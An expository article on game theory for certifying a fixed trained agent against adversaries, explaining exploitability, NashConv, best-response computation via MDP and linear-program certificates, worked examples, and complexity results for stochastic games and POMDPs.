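# Certifying a fixed trained agent against adversaries: best responses and exploitability

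## What does it mean to certify a fixed agent against every adversary?

Certifying an agent against every adversary means proving a lower bound on its average payoff that holds whatever its opponent does. The question comes from game theory, and much of the recent work on it comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent may be a poker program, a Go engine, a simulated robot or a controller that keeps a vehicle clear of other traffic. It is fixed once its training has ended and its strategy (its rule for choosing actions, including any random choices) no longer changes. The adversary is an opponent or hostile environment that chooses its actions to make the agent do as badly as possible. Exploitability measures how far the agent's worst-case average payoff falls below the best guarantee that any strategy could give.

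A certificate is evidence that no adversary in a stated class can do better than a stated amount against the agent, and a sceptic can check it without trusting whoever produced it. Most evaluations of game-playing agents offer something weaker. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) contrasted two ways to judge a strategy, entering it in a tournament and computing or bounding its worst case. Tournaments were by far the more common choice. The two methods can give very different results.

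### States, actions and strategies

In each state of a stochastic game, the players choose actions, which together with chance determine the next state and each player's reward. Players may act simultaneously, but in a turn-based game only one player acts in each state. A simple stochastic game is a turn-based game in which one player tries to reach a target state and the other tries to prevent it. Many safety questions take this form, with a collision as the target and the probability of reaching it as the payoff.

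A stochastic game with only one decision-maker is a Markov decision process, or MDP. The decision-maker sees the current state and picks an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. If the decision-maker receives only incomplete signals about the state, as a driver does in fog, the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP.

In poker, neither player can see the other's cards. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes such games using histories and information states. A history is the full record of every action so far, including the cards dealt by chance. An information state groups together all the histories that a given player cannot tell apart. In poker, it contains every deal consistent with that player's own cards, the public cards and the betting. A strategy assigns probabilities to the available actions at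 each information state, so a player following it uses the same probabilities for every history in that state. In chess and Go, everything is public, so each information state contains only one history.

The agent plays strategy $\pi$ and the adversary plays strategy $\sigma$. The agent's average payoff, over chance and both players' random choices, is $u(\pi,\sigma)$. The games here are zero-sum, meaning the adversary loses whatever the agent gains, so the adversary's average payoff is $-u(\pi,\sigma)$.

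### Guaranteed payoff, game value and exploitability

Hold $\pi$ fixed and let the adversary choose freely. The agent's guaranteed payoff is

$$g(\pi)=\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma),$$

and any $\sigma$ that attains this minimum is a best response. The agent commits first in this definition. The adversary's choice can depend on every probability in $\pi$, though it cannot depend on how the agent's random draws will come out.

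The game value is the highest guaranteed payoff that any agent strategy could achieve:

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\,g(\pi)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)=\min_{\sigma}\max_{\pi}u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The last equality is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. It means that a player loses nothing by committing first, provided the player commits to the right random mixture. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the stochastic version, in which games have finitely many states and actions, and every step has some chance of ending play, which keeps the expected total finite. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, every such game has a value, and both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

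Exploitability is the difference between the two quantities:

$$\text{exploitability of }\pi = v^*-g(\pi).$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no other strategy has a better guarantee. An agent with zero exploitability can still lose on average if its seat is the worse one, since $v^*$ may be negative. Some papers measure exploitability from the adversary's side. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023), for instance, subtracts the opponent's equilibrium payoff from its best-response payoff, which gives the same number in a zero-sum game.

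### A worked example

In rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, $v^*=0$. Playing each move a third of the time breaks even on average against every opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more because the game is symmetric. The middle columns show what each move contributes to the average payoff of a fixed agent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

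| Adversary always plays | Agent's rock (50%) | Agent's paper (25%) | Agent's scissors (25%) | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

If the adversary mixes its moves, the agent's expected payoff is a weighted average of the values in the last column, so it cannot fall below −0.25. The best response is to play paper every time, the guaranteed payoff is −0.25, and the exploitability is 0.25.

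The agent scores exactly zero on average against an opponent that plays each move a third of the time, or against any opponent that plays paper and scissors equally often. It beats any opponent that favours scissors over paper, so it would win a tournament full of such opponents despite its weakness. Tournament results therefore depend on which opponents take part. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, object to head-to-head evaluation for this reason, noting that when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, match results are a poor guide to strength.

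Testing against a perfect opponent does not solve the problem, as the uniform player shows. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a small game with a six-card deck. When they played a nearly unexploitable agent against a weak learned one, it won only about 30% of the most that could be won. An equilibrium strategy protects the player using it, but it is not designed to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

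Full-scale poker competitions show a starker gap between an agent's ranking and its worst case. Johanson and colleagues computed exact worst-case losses for entrants to the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in units of a thousandth of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per game. An agent that folds every hand loses 750 units a game, and a strong professional aims to win 50. The top-ranked agent, Rockhopper, could lose 300 to a best response. Two versions of a rival, Hyperborean, had lost to Rockhopper by about 3 units and 1 unit a game, margins close to the noise, but could lose only 135 and 141 in the worst case. PULPO, which won the competition's other event by taking more money from weak opponents, could lose 399.

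### Measuring exploitability without the game value

Finding $g(\pi)$ requires no knowledge of $v^*$. Exploitability does require it, and computing the value of a game is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy. Researchers get round this by evaluating a pair of strategies, one for each seat. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the pair, $g_1$ and $g_2$ their guaranteed payoffs, and $v_1^*$ and $v_2^*$ the values of the two seats. NashConv is the sum of both players' shortfalls:

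$$\text{NashConv}=(v_1^*-g_1)+(v_2^*-g_2)=-(g_1+g_2).$$

The game is zero-sum, so $v_2^*=-v_1^*$ and the values cancel. Two best-response computations are therefore enough. (Timbers and colleagues' published derivation drops the minus sign in its last step.) If the rock-heavy agent plays both seats, each guaranteed payoff is −0.25 and NashConv is 0.5.

"Exploitability" also has a second meaning, which can confuse a reader comparing figures. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a widely used software library for reinforcement learning in games, divides NashConv by the number of players and calls the average exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues do the same. The average suits an agent that alternates seats, because a pair of games with the seats swapped has value zero even when the value of each seat is unknown. For the rock-heavy agent in both seats, the average is 0.25, the same as the one-seat figure. If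 a uniform player takes the second seat, the average falls to 0.125, even though the first player is as exploitable as before.

NashConv is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, and neither can be negative, so it is at least as large as each of them. An evaluator who cannot compute $v^*$ can therefore still bound the fixed agent's exploitability from above by pairing the agent with any strategy for the other player and computing the pair's NashConv. The bound is valid even if that strategy is poor, though it will then be loose.

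### One adversary proves a weakness; a certificate has to cover them all

Since $g(\pi)$ is a minimum, every adversary strategy $\sigma$ satisfies $u(\pi,\sigma)\ge g(\pi)$. Subtracting both sides from the game value gives

$$v^*-u(\pi,\sigma)\;\le\;v^*-g(\pi).$$

The left side is what one adversary achieved, and the right side is the exploitability. Any successful adversary therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, regardless of how it was produced or how odd its play looks. The only remaining error is statistical, because the evaluator estimates $u(\pi,\sigma)$ from a finite number of games.

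Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built an evaluation on this inequality. Their adversary looks one action ahead and assumes that nobody bets afterwards. This strategy is crude but legal, so its average winnings are a lower bound on those of the worst-case opponent. In the 2016 competition, the margins in matches among the top three programs were below 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested lost several big blinds per hand to their adversary, far more than they would have lost by folding every hand.

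A certificate needs the opposite bound, a number $L$ with a proof that $u(\pi,\sigma)\ge L$ for every $\sigma$ in the class. Exploitability is then at most $v^*-L$. Failed attacks alone don't prove this bound, because an untried adversary, such as the one that always plays paper, may do better. In rock-paper-scissors, checking the three pure strategies is enough, since every other strategy is a mixture of them. Larger games have far too many strategies to list, so the proof has to use the structure of the game.

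A lower bound on an agent's payoff gives an upper bound on its exploitability, so *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) provides a certificate. It gives a lower bound on the expected utility that a trained agent collects while an attacker shifts the agent's observations by a limited amount. The guarantee holds only for shifts within that limit. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out that a pedestrian or another driver cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels of a car's camera image, but can act so that the camera records something strange. A certificate against small shifts in the image does not necessarily cover that kind of attacker.

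*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines a certificate with exact attacks. Its card-playing agent departs from equilibrium play to exploit weak opponents, with a computed cap on the expected loss this can cause. One of the three test opponents recomputed an exact best response every time the agent revised its strategy. In 12,000 hands across all three opponents, the expected loss never exceeded the cap by more than the solver's numerical tolerance, and the worst hand's expected loss, 0.0633, was right at the cap. Without its loss budget, the same system lost 1.79 a hand to the best-responding opponent. The guarantee comes from a proved proposition, since the 12,000 hands alone would be weak evidence. The test adds evidence that the software stays within the cap and that the cap has little slack.

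### Why assume that the agent stays fixed?

The definition of $g(\pi)$ gives the adversary a great advantage, because the agent's strategy is fixed and the adversary can tailor its own to it. This setup describes much deployed software fairly well. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also lets an attacker prepare against a model that will not change.

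The attacker can often also practice against a copy of the agent in private, losing many games before playing the one that matters. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They assumed that an attacker could run the program's neural network on any input but could not read its weights. They point out that anyone who can run a copy of the agent has this kind of access, as with a commercial or open-source Go program.

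Johanson and colleagues doubted that an adversary without advance knowledge of the complete strategy could win the worst-case 135 units a game from the least exploitable poker agent they had measured. That seems right for an adversary who has never seen the agent, but it is much less reassuring once copies of the agent circulate. A proven lower bound on $g(\pi)$ holds however the adversary found its strategy, even by a lucky guess. The bound no longer applies once the developer retrains or patches the agent, since the new version is a different $\pi$ and needs its own proof.

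Fixing the agent's policy $\pi$ also simplifies the mathematics, because the agent's behaviour becomes part of the randomness in the adversary's environment. If the adversary sees the whole state, the two-player game reduces to an MDP.

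## Why does fixing the agent make the worst case computable in polynomial time?

If the game's states are few enough to list, a computer can solve the adversary's MDP, and so find the exact worst case, in polynomial time. This means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the game's description. The computation also produces a certificate that anyone can check with simple arithmetic at each state.

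### Folding the agent into the environment

Write $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ for the probability that play moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the agent chooses action $a$ and the adversary chooses $b$. (In a turn-based game, the player who is not on the move has a single dummy action.) The fixed agent picks $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, so the adversary can average over the agent's choices:

$$P^{\pi}(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b).$$

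These are the transition probabilities of an MDP in which only the adversary makes decisions. Any intermediate rewards need the same averaging. In rock-paper-scissors, this MDP has one step and three moves to compare.

In an example with more than one step, an intruder faces a guarded computer system in state $s_0$. The intruder can strike, which leads to a breach with probability 0.3 and to capture with probability 0.7, or probe, which moves play to $s_1$. There the fixed agent, the guard, resets the system to $s_0$ with probability 0.5 and inspects it with probability 0.5. An inspection ends the game in a breach with probability 0.4 and in a capture with probability 0.6. The agent's payoff is −1 for a breach and 0 for every other outcome, so its guaranteed payoff is minus the highest breach probability that the intruder can achieve.

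Building the guard's fixed policy into the transition probabilities turns its decision at $s_1$ into a chance event. Play returns to $s_0$ half the time. The other half leads to an inspection, so the overall probabilities are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for a breach and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for a capture.

| State | Intruder's move | To $s_0$ | To $s_1$ | Breach | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | Strike | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
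| $s_0$ | Probe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $s_1$ | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The reduction to an MDP is exact because the adversary picks its move without knowing how the agent's next draw will come out, so only the average over draws matters. Every sequence of states therefore has the same probability in the MDP as in the original game, whatever strategy the adversary uses, including strategies that randomise or remember the past. Even if the adversary later learns which action the agent took, this doesn't help it, because the future depends only on the current state.

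The agent has to be fixed because, while it is still learning, $\pi$ keeps changing and so does $P^{\pi}$, which leaves the adversary with no single MDP to solve. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) separates exact reductions, which preserve values and solutions, from looser analogies between games and MDPs that fail under identifiable conditions. These analogies fail, for example, when several agents learn at once and each treats the others as part of a stationary environment.

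### Equations for the best response, and a linear program

Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability of a breach that the adversary can achieve from state $s$. It is 1 once a breach has happened and 0 after a capture. Everywhere else, the adversary picks the move with the best average over next states:

$$V(s)=\max_b\sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s'\mid s,b)\,V(s').$$

For the guarded system, the two equations are

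$$V(s_0)=\max\{0.3,\;V(s_1)\},\qquad V(s_1)=0.5\,V(s_0)+0.2.$$

Their solution is $V(s_0)=V(s_1)=0.4$. If the intruder strikes at once, it gets 0.30. If it probes once before striking, it meets an inspection half the time and otherwise returns to $s_0$ and strikes, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Probing twice before striking gives 0.375. The best response is to probe forever and never strike, because the intruder is then certain to meet an inspection eventually and get 0.40.

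A larger game has too many strategies to try one at a time. With two moves in each of 100 states, the adversary has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to assign one move to each state. Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* that strategies without memory or randomness are already optimal when the aim is to reach a target, so the adversary needs nothing more complex than such an assignment.

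A linear program avoids the enumeration. It is the problem of minimising or maximising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the values $V(s)$, and each maximum in the equations becomes one inequality per move:

$$\text{minimise }\sum_s V(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{s'}P^{\pi}(s'\mid s,b)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and move } b,$$

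with $V=1$ at a breach and $V\ge 0$ everywhere. The game with 100 states and $10^{30}$ strategies needs only 100 unknowns and 200 such inequalities. For the guarded system there are three:

$$V(s_0)\ge 0.3,\qquad V(s_0)\ge V(s_1),\qquad V(s_1)\ge 0.5\,V(s_0)+0.2.$$

Substituting the last inequality into the second gives $V(s_0)\ge 0.5\,V(s_0)+0.2$, so $V(s_0)$ is at least 0.4, and therefore $V(s_1)$ is too. The smallest values that satisfy all the constraints are $V(s_0)=V(s_1)=0.4$.

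Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki (2014), in *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochatic Games*, compute best responses using a linear program of this kind, with one variable per state. They bound the running time by at most about the fourth power of the number of states. If play can never return to an earlier state, one backward pass from the final states gives every value without a linear program.

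Linear programming has had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method runs in polynomial time. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations in that method can still grow with the number of digits in the data. This matters a little here because a trained neural network's action probabilities have many digits. In November 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose operation count depends only on the number of unknowns and inequalities.

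Other popular methods have no such bound. One family starts with some adversary strategy and repeatedly replaces moves with better ones. These methods are usually quick, but Auger and colleagues cite specially built MDPs on which some versions take exponentially many steps.

### Why the solution is a certificate

Suppose a developer gives a value for each state and claims that the value at $s_0$ bounds the risk of a breach. A sceptic can test this claim without solving for the adversary's best response. For each state and adversary move, the sceptic computes the average value after one step and checks that it is no higher than the current state's value.

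If every inequality holds, the bound follows from a short argument. Let $s_T$ be the state after $T$ steps. No move can raise the average value, so the average of $V(s_T)$ is at most $V(s_0)$. And $V(s_T)$ is 1 if a breach has happened by then and at least 0 if not, so its average is at least the probability of a breach so far. For every adversary strategy $\sigma$ and every $T$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\pi,\sigma}(\text{breach within }T\text{ steps})\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\sigma}[V(s_T)]\ \le\ V(s_0).$$

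The bound holds for every $T$, so it also holds for play without a time limit. The argument covers adversaries with memory or random choices, and it applies to any list that satisfies the inequalities, however the list was produced. Every such list is at least as high as the true breach probabilities, and the true probabilities also satisfy the inequalities. The linear program finds the lowest such list, so its solution is the true breach probabilities.

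For (0.4, 0.4) the test takes three lines.

| State and move | Value now | Average value after one step |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, strike | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $s_0$, probe | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $s_1$, no choice | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

A claim of (0.35, 0.35) would fail at $s_1$, where the average after one step is 0.375. The list (0.5, 0.5) passes and gives a correct but loose bound of 0.5. Accepting loose bounds is useful because solvers work with rounded numbers. A solver might return 0.399999 for both states, which narrowly fails the test. Rounding both up to 0.41 produces a list that passes, with a bound 0.01 too high.

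The values can also be computed as exact fractions, and these stay short. Auger and colleagues proved that when all chance comes from fair coin tosses and the game ends in a win or a loss, the denominators are at most $6^{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of coin-toss states. Each such state therefore adds at most about 1.3 bits to the denominator. Their extreme case is a row of states in which a single tail ends the attack. With forty states, the attack succeeds only if every toss is heads, which has a chance of about one in a trillion. Such a run would almost certainly not turn up in a realistic number of test games, but the certificate records its probability exactly.

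Anyone can check the adversary's best response, "always probe", by fixing that strategy and solving the remaining linear equations, which give a breach probability of 0.4. The worst case is therefore at least 0.4, and the list of values proves that it is no higher.

### Exploitability of the guard, and the trouble with loops

The intruder can get 0.30 by striking immediately, whatever the guard does. If the guard always reset, the intruder could get no more than that, because probing would not help. The game value is therefore −0.30. The fixed guard's guaranteed payoff is −0.40, so its exploitability is 0.10.

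Resetting more often does not help unless the guard always resets. A guard that inspects on 1% of visits is just as exploitable in the long run, because the intruder can wait for an inspection, although it has to wait longer. Against this guard, an intruder that probes 100 times and then strikes succeeds with probability 0.363, and one that probes 300 times first succeeds with probability 0.395. If the game had a time limit, rarer inspections would make the guard less exploitable.

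For the guard that always resets, the equations have more than one solution. They become $V(s_0)=\max\{0.3, V(s_1)\}$ and $V(s_1)=V(s_0)$, and any shared number from 0.3 up to 1 solves them. Play can circle between the two states forever, and the equations don't rule out values that are too high when it can. Křetínský and colleagues describe the same effect in any set of states that play need never leave. The correct values are the lowest solution, (0.3, 0.3), which the linear program finds because it minimises. These values pass the sceptic's test like any other valid certificate.

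Software often uses value iteration, which starts from a guess and applies the equations repeatedly. Starting from 0, the values rise towards the true breach probability from below. For the original guard, the value at $s_0$ goes 0.3, 0.3, 0.35 and so on towards 0.4. Stopping early therefore understates the breach probability, so the result is not a certificate. Křetínský and colleagues report that, with the usual stopping rule, verification tools' answers could be off by arbitrary amounts. When they wrote in 2020, PRISM-games, a tool for analysing stochastic games, offered only versions of value iteration without a precision guarantee for these problems.

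The remedy is to run a second sequence downward from 1 and stop when the two sequences are close. Against the guard that always resets, the upper sequence would stay at 1 forever, so the algorithm looks for loops like the one these resets create and lowers their values to the value of the best exit, which here is the strike worth 0.3.

Loops are a bigger problem when the agent is the one trying to reach a target, like a delivery robot that someone may obstruct. The inequalities are then reversed, so each value must be at most the average value after every adversary move. If the adversary can block the robot indefinitely, assigning the value 1 to every state in the loop passes this test even though the robot never arrives. To make the test sound again, the evaluator must first find all states from which the adversary can keep the robot away with certainty, and set their values to 0.

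### Agents with memory

So far, the agent's action probabilities have depended only on the current state. Many agents also use memory, such as the last few observations or a count of a visitor's probes. If the memory takes finitely many values, the evaluator can include it in the state. Each new state is then a pair $(s,m)$ of an old state and a memory value, and each transition updates both. With $n$ old states and $k$ memory values, the new MDP has at most $nk$ states, and everything above applies to it.

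A guard that inspects with probability 0.5 on the first visit to $s_1$ and always resets after that needs one bit of memory, which doubles the number of states from two to four. After the first visit, the intruder can do no better than strike, which succeeds with probability 0.3. At the first visit, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, which is higher than if it strikes at the outset. The best response is therefore to probe once and then strike, and the certificate is (0.35, 0.35) until the first visit ends and (0.3, 0.3) afterwards. Adding memory halves the exploitability from 0.10 to 0.05.

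The adversary in this construction sees the agent's memory as well as the state. This assumption is reasonable if the memory depends only on events that both sides observe, because an adversary with a copy of the agent can run the same updates. If the agent updates its memory with private random draws, the memory is hidden from the adversary, and the adversary's exact problem is a POMDP.

The number of memory values can be very large. Twenty bits of memory multiply the number of states by about a million. An agent that conditions on everything that has happened so far has infinitely many possible memory values, unless the game has a maximum length.

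### What changes if the agent is free to choose?

To compute the game value, the evaluator has to let the agent choose its strategy too. At $s_1$ the free guard picks whichever option leaves the intruder worse off, so the equation becomes

$$V(s_1)=\min\{V(s_0),\;0.4\}.$$

Linear programming cannot handle this minimum. Requiring $V(s_1)$ to be at least the larger of two numbers takes two inequalities, one for each number. Requiring it to be at least the smaller means that only one of those inequalities has to hold, and a linear program cannot express "one or the other". Each of the agent's states adds such an alternative, and fixing the agent's strategy removes them all. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra, in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Programming*, translate the full two-player game into a semidefinite program, a more general kind of optimisation problem that includes linear programs.

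Anne Condon introduced simple stochastic games to study this kind of difficulty. The standard question is whether the player trying to reach the target can guarantee reaching it with probability at least $c$. Such a yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" does.

Fixing one player's strategy makes it possible to prove either a "yes" or a "no". The proof of a "yes" is an optimal strategy for the player trying to reach the target, which is short because one move per state is enough. The checker fixes this strategy, solves the opponent's MDP and confirms that the probability of reaching the target is still at least $c$. The proof of a "no" is an optimal strategy for the other player, and the checker confirms that even a best response to it reaches the target with probability below $c$. With $c=0.35$ in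 the guarded system, the strategy "always reset" proves a "no", with (0.3, 0.3) as its certificate.

Simple stochastic games are therefore in NP ∩ coNP, so they cannot be NP-complete unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. However, the argument depends on being given the right strategy, and for decades every known general algorithm took exponential or nearly exponential time to find one. Strategy iteration, a classic method for the two-player game, solves the fixed-agent problem in every round. It computes a best response to the current strategy, improves the strategy at states where a better move exists, and repeats until no such state remains.

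In 2014, Auger and colleagues listed these games among the few problems in NP ∩ coNP with no known polynomial-time algorithm, and in 2020 Křetínský and colleagues called whether one exists a major open problem. In *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026) credit work from earlier that year with the first deterministic subexponential-time algorithm.

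In October, Soleymani and Farina (2026) solved simple stochastic games exactly in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial, in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. Their method keeps a cube that contains the true values, with one dimension per value. In each round, it finds which of the two opposite faces in each dimension can move inward without excluding the true values, and shrinks every side to seven-eighths of its length. The same month, OpenAI obtained a quasipolynomial algorithm for stochastic mean-payoff games, where the payoff is the long-run average reward. *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) had already shown that the two kinds of game are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

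*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives a polynomial algorithm for games with any fixed number $k$ of chance states. The algorithm starts with games that have no chance states. It keeps a strategy for each player, fixes each in turn and solves the opponent's one-player problem, so the true value lies between the two resulting guarantees. The gap between them is the pair's NashConv, and every round cuts the largest gap at least in half. The algorithm then handles chance states one at a time. Its running time is the size of the game raised to a power of order $2^k$, which is about a thousand for ten chance states.

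In a blog post of November 28, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) reports a polynomial-time algorithm from the same month without that restriction. It finds the optimal strategy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Simple stochastic games are a special case, so they are in P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms. For a turn-based game whose states fit in a list and are visible to both players, an evaluator can therefore compute both the guaranteed payoff and the game value in polynomial time, and the difference between them is the exploitability.

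Fixing the agent is still the simpler approach, and it applies to more games. It works just as well when the players move simultaneously, because the agent's random mixture only adds another set of probabilities to average over. When the agent is not fixed, Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates the values of these simultaneous-move games in quasipolynomial time.

### What the method needs

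The evaluator needs the correct transition probabilities. The rules of a board game supply them exactly, but for a vehicle controller someone has to estimate how other traffic and the vehicle behave. Small errors can have large effects when play can loop. For example, if an evaluator believes the guard always resets, but the deployed guard inspects on one visit in a hundred, the certificate gives 0.30 when the true worst case is 0.40.

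There must also be few enough states to list, because the running time is polynomial in the number of states. A game such as chess has far too many.

Finally, the adversary has to see the whole state, since the MDP lets it choose a different move in each state. In poker, this adversary could fold against one hidden hand and raise against another, which no real opponent can do.

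## Why is a partly informed adversary harder to compute than a fully informed one?

A best response is much harder to compute for an adversary that cannot see the agent's cards than for one that can. The adversary has to make the same choice in every state that looks the same to it, and a move that works against one hidden hand may fail against another. It can do no more damage than an adversary that sees the cards, since that adversary could always ignore them.

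A game with two switches, A and B, shows the difference. The agent privately draws one of four equally likely rules, and the adversary wins if its switch settings satisfy that rule. The rules are "A on or B on", "A on or B off", "A off or B on" and "A off or B off". An adversary that sees the rule can always win. An adversary that doesn't see it must set the switches the same way whichever rule was drawn, and every setting breaks exactly one of the four rules, so it wins 75% of the time.

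With 100 switches and 400 rules that each mention three switches, there are $2^{100}$ possible settings. But if the adversary sets the switches one at a time, there are only about 80,000 states, because each state only has to record the drawn rule, the next switch and whether the rule has been met yet. The fully informed adversary has an easy task, because it can look up the drawn rule and set one of its switches accordingly. The uninformed adversary can win for certain if and only if one setting obeys all 400 rules. Deciding whether such a setting exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

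### Planning over beliefs

An adversary is partly informed whenever the agent has cards, memory or random draws that the adversary cannot see. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that fixing the other players' strategies, whatever they are, turns a partially observable game into a POMDP for the remaining player. The POMDP's hidden state must include anything the agent remembers that the adversary cannot see.

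The adversary's substitute for the state is its belief, which assigns each state a probability given everything observed so far. Write $\beta(s)$ for the belief and $P^{\pi}(s',o\mid s,b)$ for the probability that move $b$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and produces observation $o$. After making move $b$ and observing $o$, the adversary updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$\beta'(s')=\frac{\sum_{s}\beta(s)\,P^{\pi}(s',o\mid s,b)}{\sum_{s''}\sum_{s}\beta(s)\,P^{\pi}(s'',o\mid s,b)}.$$

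The numerator is the probability of observing $o$ and ending up in $s'$. The denominator is the probability of observing $o$ at all.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and stores the result as a secret bit. The adversary has one guess and wins if it guesses the bit correctly. Before guessing, it may peek as often as it likes. On each peek, there is a 10% chance that the agent catches the adversary and wins the game. Otherwise, the adversary sees a reading of the bit that is correct 80% of the time.

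The adversary starts with a belief of 0.5 that the bit is 1. If a peek shows a 1, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36 for "the bit is 1" and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 for "the bit is 0", so the new belief is 0.36/0.45 = 0.8. Each further 1 multiplies the odds by four, and each 0 divides them by four. Two 1s therefore give odds of 16 to 1, or a belief of 0.941, and a 1 and a 0 return the belief to 0.5.

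| Adversary's plan | Chance of not getting caught | Accuracy of the guess | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Peek once, then guess | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Peek twice, then guess | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| Peek three times, follow the majority | 0.729 | 0.896 | 0.653 |

The second peek adds risk without adding accuracy. If it agrees with the first, the adversary's guess stays the same. If it disagrees, the adversary again has only a 50% chance of guessing right. A plan can also depend on the readings, such as peeking until one value has appeared two more times than the other. This plan succeeds with probability 0.70, which is still worse than peeking once.

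The evaluator can prove that no plan beats 0.72 with the same kind of certificate as in the fully informed case, except that it assigns a value to each belief instead of each state. The value at each belief must be at least what the adversary gets by guessing now and at least what it gets on average by peeking first.

| Belief in the likelier value | Claimed value | Guess now | Peek first |
|---|---|---|---|
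| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 × (0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.72) ≈ 0.783 |
| 0.941 or higher | Same as the belief | Same as the belief | At most 0.9 |

In the middle row, 0.68 is the probability that the next reading agrees with the current belief. The last row covers the infinitely many beliefs in which the adversary is more than 90% sure, because the risk of another peek then outweighs even the gain from becoming certain.

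Few games have such a short table. Twenty readings can form about a million sequences, but here only the number of 1s matters, so they lead to just 21 beliefs. If the agent instead flipped its bit with probability 10% between peeks, recent readings would count for more than old ones. The adversary's belief that the bit is now 1 would be 0.42 after reading a 1 and then a 0, but 0.58 after reading a 0 and then a 1. Almost every sequence could then produce its own belief, and the number of sequences doubles with each peek.

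An agent can cause the same difficulty with a single private random draw. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) studies opponents whose moves depend on the current state and a fixed number of past steps. A best response to one known strategy of this kind needs no more memory than the opponent has. If the opponent privately draws one of several such strategies at the start and keeps to it, any fixed amount of memory may be too little, because every past move is evidence about which strategy it drew. Zhu and Lin also proved that this best response is hard to compute.

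### A limited number of steps: PSPACE-complete

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best strategy in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is at most the length of the game's description. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class.

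Polynomial memory is enough because a computer can explore the adversary's moves and observations one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. There may be exponentially many branches, so this can take exponential time. The problem is this hard because chance can set every second switch in the switch game, in full view of the adversary. A plan must then specify how to set each remaining switch for every combination of earlier chance outcomes. Deciding whether some plan obeys all the rules whatever chance does is quantified satisfiability, the standard PSPACE-complete problem. If the adversary observes nothing, its plan is a list of moves, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is then NP-complete.

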